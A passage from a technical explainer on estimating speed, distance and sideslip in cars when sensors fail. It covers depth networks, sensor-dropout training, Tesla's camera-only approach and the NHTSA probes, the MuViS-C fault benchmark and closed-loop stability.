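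The other network, MegaDepth, learned from collections of internet photographs. It gives depth only up to an unknown scale factor, so it can show that one car is twice as far away as another, but not whether they are at 20 and 40 m or at 30 and 60 m. A car could find the factor from the known height of its camera, or from how far it has travelled between two images. The second method requires the car's speed, so losing the speed sensor might also make the distance estimate worse.

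On 1,000 images from KITTI, a collection of recordings from driving in and around a mid-size city, MonoDepth's average relative error was 9% and MegaDepth's was 32%. An error of 9% at 50 m would be 4.5 m. These figures cover all kinds of surfaces, not just vehicles, and newer networks do better, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurately a current system could estimate the distance to a lorry.

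Rill used depth mainly to estimate the car's own speed. Nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones, so knowing their depth lets the system convert this movement into speed. On 15 KITTI recordings, adding MonoDepth cut the RMSE for speed from 2.47 to 1.47 m/s. Using the full image and compensating for turns cut it to 0.98 m/s. However, Rill fitted a scale factor using true speeds from the recordings, and a car would need that factor before its speed sensor failed. If one camera supplied both the backup speed and the backup distance, mud on the lens could spoil both.

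When Rill gave the networks only a cropped part of each image, the speed error of the best combination roughly doubled, from 1.47 to 2.97 m/s. This fits the idea that depth networks rely on the surrounding scene, but the network that measured image movement also got worse on crops, so the experiment doesn't show how much each network added to the error.

The scene cues that a network uses to estimate distance can mislead it. A car on the upper deck of a transporter appears higher in the image than a car on the road at the same distance, so a network that has learned to link height in the image with distance may place it too far away. Fog makes nearby objects pale and indistinct, as distant objects often are in clear weather. If a new lens doubles the focal length, every object appears twice as large, and a network trained with the old lens may halve its distance estimates.

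### Detection networks that can lose a sensor

Some cars combine several kinds of sensor, as BMW does with radar, lidar and cameras. A detection network can convert their data into a shared overhead map of the surroundings, then estimate each object's position, size and speed. If the network always had data from every sensor during training, it may depend on a pattern that disappears when one sensor fails.

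A common remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. Let *x*_C, *x*_L and *x*_R be the data from the camera, lidar and radar, and let each *m* be 1 if the sensor is present and 0 if it is missing. With *f*_θ as the network, training minimizes the average of

*L*( *f*_θ(*m*_C *x*_C, *m*_L *x*_L, *m*_R *x*_R), *y* )

where *y* holds the true positions of the objects and *L* measures the error of the network's answer. Because the combination of sensors keeps changing, the network has to learn to give a usable answer with whatever remains. Another design trains a separate branch for each sensor or combination and selects among their answers. The mask that Dahal and colleagues used for speed estimation works on a similar principle.

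This training cannot replace missing information. If the camera fails, the network still receives measured distances from the lidar, though it may confuse a signpost with a pedestrian. If the lidar fails, the network has to infer distance from images and any radar returns. Detectors that combine cameras and lidar therefore generally lose much more accuracy without the lidar than without the cameras. If the radar fails, the car loses its direct measurement of relative speed and, in fog, possibly its best view of the road ahead.

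The usual scores make it hard to tell whether the remaining accuracy is good enough for following another vehicle. On nuScenes, the driving dataset Dahal and colleagues used, average precision combines results for four limits on position error (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m). At the loosest limit, a car 4 m from its estimated position still counts as correctly detected. The benchmark also scores cars only up to 50 m away, but a car braking hard (8 m/s²) from 120 km/h needs 69 m to stop, not counting reaction time. A detector could therefore keep a good score after losing its lidar and still detect a stationary car too late on a motorway.

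Losing one of several cameras is easier to handle if their views overlap. Tesla's recall notice *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* concerns software that should detect when something blocks a camera in the pillar between the doors. Tesla states that overlapping cameras and a network that processes video still allow safe lane changes without that camera, but the notice gives no error figures for distance. The overlap helps only if another camera still has the relevant vehicle in view, which rain or glare affecting several cameras could prevent.

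### Predicting the gap from the last measurement

A car doesn't lose all knowledge of the lorry ahead when its radar fails. It knows the last gap *g*₀, both vehicles' speeds and perhaps their accelerations. If the accelerations stay constant, the gap after *t* seconds is

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ + (*v*_lead − *v*_own)*t* + ½(*a*_lead − *a*_own)*t*²

The same equation can help expose a radar whose readings are physically implausible. As a substitute for the radar, its weakness is that the lorry's driver may brake after the last measurement. If the software assumes that the lorry keeps a constant speed, but it brakes at a rate *b*, the error is ½*bt*²:

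| Time since the last measurement | Lorry brakes at 3 m/s² | Lorry brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 6 m | 16 m |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 36 m |

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, often uses a gap of a little over a second. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2021) uses a gap of 1.2 seconds plus 1 m in its tests, or 41 m at 120 km/h. Prediction could therefore cover a dropout of a few tenths of a second, but if the lorry made an emergency stop, nearly the whole gap could be gone within three seconds. A learned model might detect when braking is likely, for example from the traffic further ahead, but it can't predict every emergency.

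Existing cars usually have a cruder fallback. *Integrating Inter-vehicular Communication, Vehicle Localization, and a Digital Map* (Lin and Eskandarian, 2019) reports that when adaptive cruise control loses the vehicle ahead, the car normally holds a constant speed until the sensor finds it again. The driver has to watch for danger in the meantime.

### Messages from the vehicle ahead

In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the vehicle ahead uses radio to transmit its intended acceleration, which the follower's own sensors can't detect. The follower can therefore react sooner and keep a shorter gap, 0.55 instead of 1.2 seconds in the implementation that Boddupalli and colleagues use. Radar or lidar normally supplies the distance and relative speed. If that sensor fails, the software can put the transmitted acceleration into the equation above, but small errors accumulate, as they do when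 a car estimates its speed from an accelerometer.

Lin and Eskandarian avoid this accumulation by sending positions. The follower receives the other vehicle's position, compares it with its own and uses a map of the lane's centre to calculate the distance along the road:

1. The software selects the map points around both vehicles and fits a curve, *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, through them.
2. It projects both positions onto the curve, because neither vehicle is exactly in the middle of the lane.
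3. It calculates the length of the curve between the two projected points, *L* = ∫√(1 + (2*ax* + *b*)²) d*x*.

On a bend, this gives the distance along the road instead of the shorter straight line between the vehicles. To get the clear gap, the software also has to allow for the vehicles' lengths and antenna positions.

The method was tested with two small robots on a laboratory track. An overhead camera stood in for satellite navigation and supplied positions twice a second. Between these updates, each robot estimated its position from its wheel speeds and an inertial sensor. The robots exchanged messages 20 times a second. In the first test, the follower used no range sensor. It aimed to stay 0.8 seconds behind the other robot and averaged 0.800 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.026 seconds.

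This shows that the calculated distance was smooth enough to control a robot, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because no separate range sensor measured the gap in that run. In a second test, the follower used an infrared range sensor on the straights and switched to the calculated distance in the bends. The average gap was again about 0.80 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.036 seconds.

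The switching rule would not suit a real car. The leader moved at a constant 0.5 m/s, and the correct gap was 0.6 m, so the follower discarded any infrared reading below 0.55 m or above 0.65 m. If the leader had braked sharply, the software could have rejected a correct reading of the shrinking gap. Lin and Eskandarian acknowledge that real cars need different conditions and left high-speed tests on cars to later work.

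The method also needs both vehicles to know their positions to within centimetres. If each has an independent error of 2 m along the road, the typical error in the gap is 2.8 m. Delay adds to the error. At 120 km/h, a position that is 0.1 seconds old is 3.3 m out of date unless the software corrects for it. The robots used their wheel speeds to update their positions, so in a similar car, a faulty speed signal could also corrupt the distance estimate. The method can't detect a pedestrian, a fallen load or a vehicle without a transmitter.

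Messages may also be wrong or malicious. Boddupalli and colleagues built a system that uses machine learning to detect suspicious messages and, when it finds one, relies more on the car's own sensors, which they assume are trustworthy. But a car that uses messages because its radar has failed has lost the measurement it would use to check them.

A car that follows another closely has little time to respond to a sensor failure. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *An Extendable Maneuver Management Framework with Fault-Tolerant Mechanism*, designed software for platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together. They consider gaps of less than 20 m, or 0.8 seconds at 90 km/h. If a radar or radio fails, they argue, only asking the driver to take over could lead to a chain of collisions. Their software therefore switches to a simpler controller that can work without the failed part, and the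 driver takes over afterwards. They tested the wider framework in simulation and with miniature vehicles. A driverless car would need an alternative to the driver taking over.

### Assuming that the blind area is occupied

A more cautious approach is to treat any place the car can't observe as if it might contain an object. The software doesn't have to estimate the distance to an unseen car. It assumes that there is one just beyond the area it can confirm to be clear, and limits its speed accordingly. If the clear distance is *D*, the reaction time is *t*_r and the car can brake at *b*, it has to satisfy

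*vt*_r + *v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *D*

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest permissible speeds are:

| Distance confirmed clear | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h |
| 25 m | 52 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h |

This calculation assumes a stationary object. An oncoming vehicle would require a larger margin. The software should also use the lower end of its distance estimate for *D*. If a camera system estimates that the road is clear for 50 m, with an error of up to 10 m, the software should set *D* to 40 m.

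The assumption protects the car only once it has slowed down. If the confirmed distance suddenly drops from 150 to 25 m at 120 km/h, slowing gently to 52 km/h at 2 m/s² takes more than 9 seconds and about 225 m. During that time, the car is moving too fast to stop within the confirmed distance. Braking harder shortens this period but increases the risk of being hit from behind. The car therefore still needs a prediction based on what its sensors detected just before the fault, at least for the first few seconds.

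The same caution can restrict where the car stops. If the car loses the sensor that covers the lane between it and the hard shoulder, it has to assume that another vehicle is in that lane and stay in its own, unless a camera can confirm that the lane is clear.

### Tesla's cars without radar or ultrasonic sensors

Tesla has used camera-based distance estimation across a large fleet. It did so by choice rather than in response to a sensor failure, so the cars' software is designed to work without ranging sensors. Tesla states on its support page that it removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla reasoned that people drive by sight, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same without radar data interfering. Until May 2022, Tesla limited its automatic steering to 75 mph (121 km/h) on cars without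 radar.

In October 2022, Tesla also began building cars without ultrasonic sensors. Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach* reports that Tesla removed 12 per car, from the front and rear bumpers. Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision* reports that an occupancy network replaced them. This type of network estimates which parts of the space around the car contain something solid, without necessarily identifying the object.

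The replacement was not ready for every function. A copy of Tesla's notice in the forum thread *Tesla announced today that they are transitioning away from ultrasonic sensors* lists parking alerts, automatic parking and two features for moving the car remotely as temporarily affected. Tesla promised to restore them once they matched the performance of existing cars. Parking is demanding because the bodywork can hide a low object close to the bumper. The software then has to predict the object's position from an earlier measurement.

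Poor distance estimates may also make a car brake for no apparent reason. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. The incident count alone can't show whether removing radar made such braking more common.

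NHTSA opened a separate investigation concerning poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's software that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, citing Reuters). The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

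NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether the software can detect when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either missed these conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A small average distance error on clear days is of little use when the software fails to detect or track the vehicle ahead.

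Tesla began updating its detection of poor visibility in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents. The agency thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the number of known crashes doesn't reliably measure how often the problem occurs. It also doesn't show how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

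NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks for material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks for Tesla's poor-visibility tests from before and after it removed radar, and for the maximum detection distance and the accuracy of relative speed estimates in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

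The investigation remains open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall. The most recent filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), is dated 6 August and gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on the radar document and the before-and-after tests. The figures for detection distance and relative speed were still due on 12 August.

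## How accurate are virtual sensors when their own inputs are faulty?

The sensors that feed a virtual sensor can also fail, sometimes while still giving plausible readings. In September 2026, Brandt and colleagues published MuViS-C, the first benchmark of how such faults affect virtual sensors in several fields. With one faulty input, the average error rose by 28% to 111%, depending on the type of model. In the worst cases, the estimates were no better than guessing the same value every time.

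### The common signal faults

*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) divides sensor faults into bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults, which include stuck-at faults. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) lists similar faults, plus outliers and trimming. *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025) merges the two lists into the seven faults below, where *x* is a healthy sensor's reading and *x̃* is the faulty reading.

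| Fault | Formula | Example for a speed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *x̃* = *x* + *b* | Always reads 5 km/h too high |
| Drift | *x̃* = *x* + *b*(*t*) | The error grows by 1 km/h every minute |
| Noise | *x̃* = *x* + *ε*, with *ε* random | Readings scatter around the true speed |
| Scaling | *x̃* = *ax* | Always reads 10% too high |
| Outliers | *x̃* = *x* + *m*(*t*)*δ*(*t*), with *m* mostly 0 and sometimes 1 | A single reading of 140 km/h at a steady 80 |
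| Trimming | *x̃* = *x* within [*l*, *u*], otherwise the nearer limit | Never reads more than 100 km/h |
| Stuck-at | *x̃* = *C* | Reads 80 km/h whatever the car does |

The formulas describe how a fault changes the signal, whatever the physical cause. In a piezoelectric accelerometer, for example, a crystal turns mechanical stress into a voltage. If the crystal comes partly loose from its mounting, less stress reaches it and the readings shrink, which is a scaling fault. Changes in temperature can cause bias or drift. A loose wire can make the signal come and go, and Balaban and colleagues consider such intermittent faults the hardest to diagnose. MuViS-C doesn't include them, although its outliers are somewhat similar.

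Balaban and colleagues also noted that few recordings of real sensor faults exist. Researchers therefore usually use software to add faults to recordings from healthy sensors, as MuViS-C does.

### How MuViS-C works

MuViS-C uses the nine datasets of the earlier MuViS benchmark. Four concern vehicles. Three of these are for estimating the lateral velocity of vintage racing cars, and one is for estimating the temperature of a car's front left tyre. The other five concern air pollution (two datasets), battery charge, heart rate and the concentration of a chemical. None is for estimating forward speed or the distance to an object, so the results are only indirect evidence about replacing sensors that measure these.

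Brandt and colleagues compared six types of model. Two of them, XGBoost and CatBoost, are gradient-boosted trees. The other four are neural networks. TST is a transformer, and xLSTM-Mixer is a recurrent network. ModernTCN slides learned filters along the signals. PatchTSMixer cuts the signals into short pieces and combines them with simple layers.

The test has five steps:

1. Rescale every input channel so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
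2. Train the model on healthy data and measure its RMSE on separate test data.
3. Choose one channel, one of ten fault modes and one of twenty severities *s*, from 0.05 to 1. There are ten modes because drift, scaling and trimming each come in two versions.
4. Add the fault to that channel, leave the others intact, and measure the RMSE again.
5. Repeat this for every combination. Tyre temperature has 11 input channels, so each model gets 10 × 11 × 20 = 2,200 error values.

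At severity *s*, a bias adds 3*s* standard deviations to every reading, while a stuck-at fault fixes the reading at 3*s* standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a speed channel has a mean of 80 km/h and a standard deviation of 20 km/h:

| Severity | Bias: reading at a true 100 km/h | Stuck-at: reading at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 103 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 0.5 | 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 1 | 160 km/h | 140 km/h |

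At a severity of 0.05, the biased sensor is still useful, but the stuck sensor provides no information. The tested range also omits some important cases, such as a dead sensor that reads zero. In this example, that reading would be 4 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the benchmark's stuck values are all above the mean.

Drift here means an error that grows from zero to its full size within a single input window, which lasts one second for lateral velocity. A real sensor that drifts over several hours would have an almost constant error during that second, so the results for bias are probably a better guide to slow drift than the results for drift.

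MuViS-C has three measures of robustness. Let *E*(*d*, *c*, *s*) be the RMSE with fault *d* on channel *c* at severity *s*.

- The mean error under corruption is the average of *E*(*d*, *c*, *s*) over all faults, channels and severities.
- The relative error is this mean divided by the error on clean data. A value of 1.5 means that faults raise the error by 50% on average.
- The crossing severity is the lowest *s* at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than always predicting the average of the training data.

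### Results for the vehicle datasets

The table shows the RMSE for the racing dataset from Monterey and for tyre temperature, with healthy inputs and averaged over all the faults.

| Model | Lateral velocity, healthy | Lateral velocity, faulty | Tyre temperature, healthy | Tyre temperature, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.12 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 3.7° | 4.4° |
| CatBoost | 0.11 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 3.8° | 5.0° |
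| xLSTM-Mixer | 0.10 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 3.8° | 4.5° |
| Transformer (TST) | 0.11 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 3.8° | 8.2° |
| ModernTCN | 0.12 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 2.4° | 11.4° |
| PatchTSMixer | 0.27 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 3.9° | 7.9° |

Always predicting the average would give errors of about 0.65 m/s and 8.3 degrees, so the lateral-velocity estimates were still useful on average, even though some errors nearly doubled. On the other two racing datasets, the trees had errors of 0.11 or 0.12 m/s with faulty inputs, and the networks had errors of 0.12 to 0.23 m/s.

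For tyre temperature, ModernTCN was by far the most accurate model with healthy inputs, but with one faulty input it was worse on average than a constant guess. This dataset has only 280 test windows, but ModernTCN was sensitive to faulty inputs in other datasets too. It was the most accurate model with healthy inputs in six of the nine datasets, but its error rose the most when an input was faulty, by 111% on average. XGBoost's error rose the least of the six models, by 28%.

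*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch between accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to faults in models that predict future values, with faults on up to half the channels at once. On data from a wind turbine, ModernTCN was slightly more accurate than a simple recurrent network on clean inputs, but the recurrent network had the lowest error of all the models under its worst fault. A manufacturer that chooses a model by its accuracy on clean inputs could therefore pick one that handles faults poorly.

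Relative error can be misleading on its own, because an error that is already large with working inputs tends to grow by a smaller factor when inputs are faulty. On the Monterey data, PatchTSMixer had the lowest relative error of the six models, 1.25, but the largest actual error. On heart rate, ModernTCN's error more than doubled but was still the lowest. Actual error matters more than relative error in a car, because the car has to act on the estimate it gets.

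### Why trees might be more robust

Brandt and colleagues suggest that the way tree models work makes them resistant to faulty inputs, but they did not test the cause. A plausible explanation is that a decision tree only compares each reading with a threshold. If the threshold is 100 km/h, a faulty reading of 300 km/h has the same effect as one of 101 km/h. In a neural network, a larger input error can push the estimate further from the truth.

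Trees don't always have this advantage. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports a test in which half the readings, chosen at random, were replaced with zeros. XGBoost's error rose by 145%, compared with 57% for an LSTM and 85% for a transformer. XGBoost received summary statistics for each window, which the zeros distorted, whereas the trees in MuViS-C receive the individual readings.

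Repeating the last valid reading instead of inserting zeros brought the LSTM's error back to its normal level. This works because the gaps are short, and it would help much less if a car's sensor sent no readings throughout a 17-second stop.

### Which faults do the most damage

On average across all models and datasets, including models trained to handle faults, stuck-at faults raised the error by 92% and bias faults raised it by 81%. Noise and linear drift each raised it by about 55%, outliers by 19%, and the two kinds of trimming by 7% and 13%. Noise may do less damage than bias because random errors partly cancel out over a window of readings, while a constant offset does not.

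On all four vehicle datasets, each of the six models became no better than a constant guess at a severity of 0.15 or less. These crossing severities do not necessarily mean that small errors make the models useless, because they are measured on the single worst combination of fault and channel, and a stuck-at fault is a total loss of the channel even at a severity of 0.05.

For tyre temperature, stuck channels are enough to explain the early crossings of two models. Brandt and colleagues also tested a stuck-at fault with a severity of 0, in which the channel always reads its mean. The average error was 9.0 degrees for the transformer and 11.2 for ModernTCN, both above the 8.3 degrees of the constant guess. Crossing severity did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.187), so it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

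### Training a model to expect faults

Brandt and colleagues tried three ways to make the transformer more robust. The first, adversarial training, searches for the small input changes that most worsen the estimate and trains the model to estimate correctly despite them. The second removes channels at random during training, as engineers do with detection networks that must keep working when a camera or lidar fails. The third pretrains the network to restore signals corrupted by simulated faults.

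The table shows the RMSE for lateral velocity on the Monterey data, with CatBoost for comparison. In the last column, one channel at a time is stuck at its mean.

| Model | Healthy inputs | Average over all faults | One channel at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 0.11 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 0.21 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Transformer, randomly missing channels | 0.16 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
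| Transformer, pretraining on faults | 0.15 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| CatBoost, ordinary training | 0.11 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

All three methods made the transformer less accurate on clean data. Across the nine datasets, its error rose by 33% with adversarial training, 27% with missing channels and 20% with pretraining. There were exceptions, such as tyre temperature, where adversarial training reduced the error from 3.8 to 3.5 degrees.

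The benefit also depends on how error is measured. On the Monterey data, adversarial training cut the relative error from 1.90 to 1.18, but the actual error with faults rose from 0.21 to 0.25 m/s. Only pretraining reduced the actual error on all three racing datasets, and CatBoost did at least as well without any special training. Windmann and colleagues likewise found no method that helped consistently. Adversarial training made their forecasts less sensitive to faults on two datasets but more sensitive on a third.

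The loss of clean accuracy is easiest to explain for training with missing channels. MuViS-C uses the version developed in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024). For each training example, the software randomly picks one of the 2^*C* − 1 ways to keep at least one of the *C* channels. The tyre-temperature task has 11 channels, so a typical example is missing about half of them. Only one example in 2,047 has all 11, which is the normal situation in a working car.

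Mena and colleagues suspect that their model learned too little about complete data for this reason. In their test on air pollution in Chinese cities, training on random combinations of sensors reduced the share of the variation that the model explained with all sensors working from 92% to 50%. Removing sensors less often during training seems to limit this loss of accuracy. In a test on the moisture of vegetation, the share fell from 71% to 55% with random combinations, but only to 66% with a dropout rate of 25%. A carmaker could similarly concentrate the training on the few failures it wants the car to survive.

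### Replacing a faulty channel with its mean

If a detector can tell which channel is faulty, the software can replace that channel with its mean from the training data. In the earlier example, the estimator would then receive 80 km/h at any speed. With this replacement, the transformer trained with missing channels had only 3.4% more error than on clean data, averaged over the nine datasets. The increase was 36% for XGBoost and 72% for the ordinary transformer. The first transformer's small increase is expected because it was trained with missing channels set to zero, which is also the mean of a rescaled channel.

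But the 3.4% is relative to the transformer's error on clean inputs, which the special training had already raised. On the Monterey data, the specially trained transformer's error was 0.16 m/s, only slightly lower than CatBoost's 0.17 m/s. On one of the other racing datasets, XGBoost's error was lower than the transformer's, at 0.10 m/s compared with 0.11 m/s. Over all nine datasets, CatBoost's error was about 11% higher than the transformer's, a much smaller gap than the relative errors suggest.

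The average over channels can also hide an important weakness. MuViS-C lists 22 input channels for lateral velocity, although the original benchmark gave 12. On the Monterey data, losing one channel raised the error by 1.6% on average. That average would be the same if losing one channel raised the error by 35% and losing any of the other 21 had no effect. A carmaker would need a separate result for each channel, especially for the sensor it wants to replace.

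The method also relies on a detector that notices every fault and identifies the faulty channel. When the detector missed a noisy channel, training with missing channels didn't help, and the error rose by 89%, compared with 84% for the ordinary transformer. The training did help with an undetected stuck-at fault, where the error rose by 73% instead of 153%.

Since the car needs a detector anyway, it could use an ordinary model while all the sensors work and switch to the specially trained one after a fault. This would avoid the loss of accuracy in normal driving, but Brandt and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

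### Several faults at once

MuViS-C corrupts only one channel at a time, so a model that copes with one missing wheel speed may be relying on the other three. In a car, a single electrical fault can disable all four wheel-speed sensors, so the results may be too optimistic for common-cause failures.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when more sensors fail. Its models used eight sensors to detect events and were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With four sensors missing, the score was 0.74 after ordinary training and 0.98 after training with missing sensors. With seven missing, the scores were 0.54 and 0.59 respectively, so the training helped little when only one sensor remained. Training with missing sensors did not measurably lower the score on clean data, but both models scored perfectly there, so the task may have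 been too easy to reveal a difference.

Another option is to leave vulnerable signals out of the estimator. Schäfke, Ehlers and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles*, trained neural networks on a compact car and tested them on an SUV and a van. One version used only acceleration, yaw rate and steering angle, so a fault in the wheel-speed sensors could not affect it directly. It was about as accurate, on average across the two new vehicles, as versions that included wheel speeds.

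None of the versions was very accurate on the new vehicles, though. With healthy sensors, the network chosen for further tests had an error of 0.027 m/s on the original compact car, 0.244 m/s on the SUV and 0.499 m/s on the van. The errors on the SUV and van are about 9 and 19 times as large as on the compact car, whereas the faults in MuViS-C less than doubled the average lateral-velocity error of every model. Some of the increase may come from differences in the test drives, which for the van included manoeuvres outside the range of the training data.

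Schäfke and colleagues also added random offsets to the acceleration signals during training, typically about 0.3 m/s², the offset gravity would cause if the sensor were tilted by 1.8 degrees. This reduced the error by 7% on the van and by 3% on the SUV, though the change on the SUV was within the normal variation between training runs. They tested the networks on recordings from working sensors, so the improvement shows better tolerance of differences between vehicles. It remains unknown how well the networks would cope with a sensor that fails during a drive.

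## What happens when a car is controlled using the estimate?

Most of the tests so far ran the estimator on recorded data and compared its output with the true values. In such a test, an error in the estimate does not affect later sensor readings. In a closed loop, where a controller uses the estimate to steer, brake or drive the car, an error changes how the car moves, which changes the readings the estimator receives next. An estimator with a small average error on recordings can therefore still make a car unstable.

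The most direct evidence concerns the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction in which a car points and the direction in which it travels. If the car moves forward at *v*ₓ and sideways at *v*ᵧ, the angle is

*β* = arctan(*v*ᵧ / *v*ₓ)

A car moving at 20 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways has a sideslip angle of 2.9 degrees. A large angle means the car is sliding. Sensors that measure the angle directly are too expensive for most production cars, so engineers want to estimate it.

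### How an error grows in the loop

Suppose a car is cornering so close to the limit of its grip that any slide grows by 20% every tenth of a second unless something corrects it. Let *d* be the difference between the actual and planned sideslip, in degrees, and *d̂* the estimate of that difference. At each step, the controller steers to remove half of the estimated difference:

*d*_next = 1.2*d* − 0.5*d̂*

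The table compares three estimators.

| Estimate *d̂* | Error when *d* is 0.5° | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | none | The slide shrinks by 30% at each step |
| *d* + 1° | 1° | The car settles about 1.7° from the plan |
| 0.3*d* | 0.35° | The slide grows by 5% at each step |

On a recording full of half-degree slides, the third estimator has a much smaller error than the second. But when the car is controlled using the third estimator, a slide of 0.5 degrees grows to 5.7 degrees within five seconds, because the controller always corrects too little. The second estimator's constant error only shifts the car's course.

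Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, worked out a general condition for such errors to stay bounded. They considered a learned virtual sensor that is accurate near its training data and gets worse further away. Let *R*₀ be its largest error on the training data and *S* the rate at which the error can grow with distance from that data. Let *D* be how far the car would stray from the training data even with perfect measurements, and *G* how far a measurement error of one unit can push it. The error *e* and the distance *d* from the training data then limit each other:

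*e* ≤ *R*₀ + *Sd*

*d* ≤ *D* + *Ge*

Substituting the second into the first gives

*e* ≤ (*R*₀ + *SD*) / (1 − *SG*)

This holds only if *SG* is less than 1 and the car stays in the region where *S* is valid. With *R*₀ = 0.5, *D* = 1 and *G* = 2, if *S* is 0.1, the error can't exceed 0.75. If *S* is 0.4, the limit is 4.5, and if *S* is 0.5, there is no limit. A test on recordings that resemble the training data measures only *R*₀, which is the same in all three cases.

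Dean and colleagues showed that for some systems a bound like this can't be relaxed. In their example, a controller sets the acceleration of an object to hold it at a target. They constructed a sensor error that is zero at the target but grows so quickly with distance from it that the object does not settle there.

In the same study, a simulated vehicle with simplified dynamics estimated its position from dashboard-camera images. Standard controllers drove it away from the places covered by the training images until the position estimate failed. Controllers designed to respect the bound kept it close to those places. The camera worked properly throughout, so the standard controllers' response to ordinary estimation errors was enough to cause the failures.

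Research on driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path, has found a similar gap between results on recordings and in closed loops. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners' scores on recorded data with their scores in closed-loop simulation. How closely a planner matched the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with how well it drove (*ρ* = −0.36, *p* = 0.43). A recorded-data score that included safety and progress did correlate (*ρ* = 0.90), although it ranked some planners in the wrong order. One explanation, from *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that a recording tests the software in situations that a human driver reached, whereas in a closed loop the software must handle situations it created itself. Although this research concerns planners rather than sensors, an estimator in a closed loop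 has the same problem.

### Why delay matters

An estimate can be accurate but late. Suppose a controller reduces a steering error *ε* at a rate proportional to the error it receives, which is *τ* seconds old:

d*ε*/d*t* = −*kε*(*t* − *τ*)

The error always dies away if there is no delay, but with a delay *τ* it does so only if *kτ* is less than π/2. For a fast controller with *k* = 4 per second, the delay limit is 0.39 seconds. At a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car swings from side to side before settling. At 0.45 seconds, each swing is larger than the last, because the controller is still correcting an error to the left after the car has moved to the right.

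This problem is often hard to see in recordings. A speed estimate that is 0.3 seconds late has no error at constant speed, but it is off by 2.4 m/s when the car brakes at 8 m/s². Its average error would be small on a recording of mostly steady driving.

Some delay is hard to avoid. An estimator that runs 20 times a second can be 0.05 seconds out of date before its result reaches the controller. Long input windows may add more delay. A plain average over one second lags about half a second behind a steadily changing signal, though a network can learn to give recent readings more weight. The four-second window that produced Or's best speed estimates might therefore be a poor choice for emergency braking.

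A slower controller tolerates more delay. With *k* = 1 per second, the limit is 1.6 seconds. So an estimate that is unsuitable for catching a skid might be good enough for slowing gently to a stop, as long as the car doesn't have to manoeuvre suddenly on the way.

### Training a network to repair its inputs

In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt and colleagues went beyond recordings and put a learned estimator into the control loop of a real car. They first developed a way to prepare the network for faulty inputs, which they later included in their benchmark as pretraining on faults. For lateral velocity, it works as follows:

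1. Take one second of 11 signals, with 20 readings of each, and rescale every signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Corrupt about a tenth of these 220 readings, in runs long enough to cover a whole signal on average.
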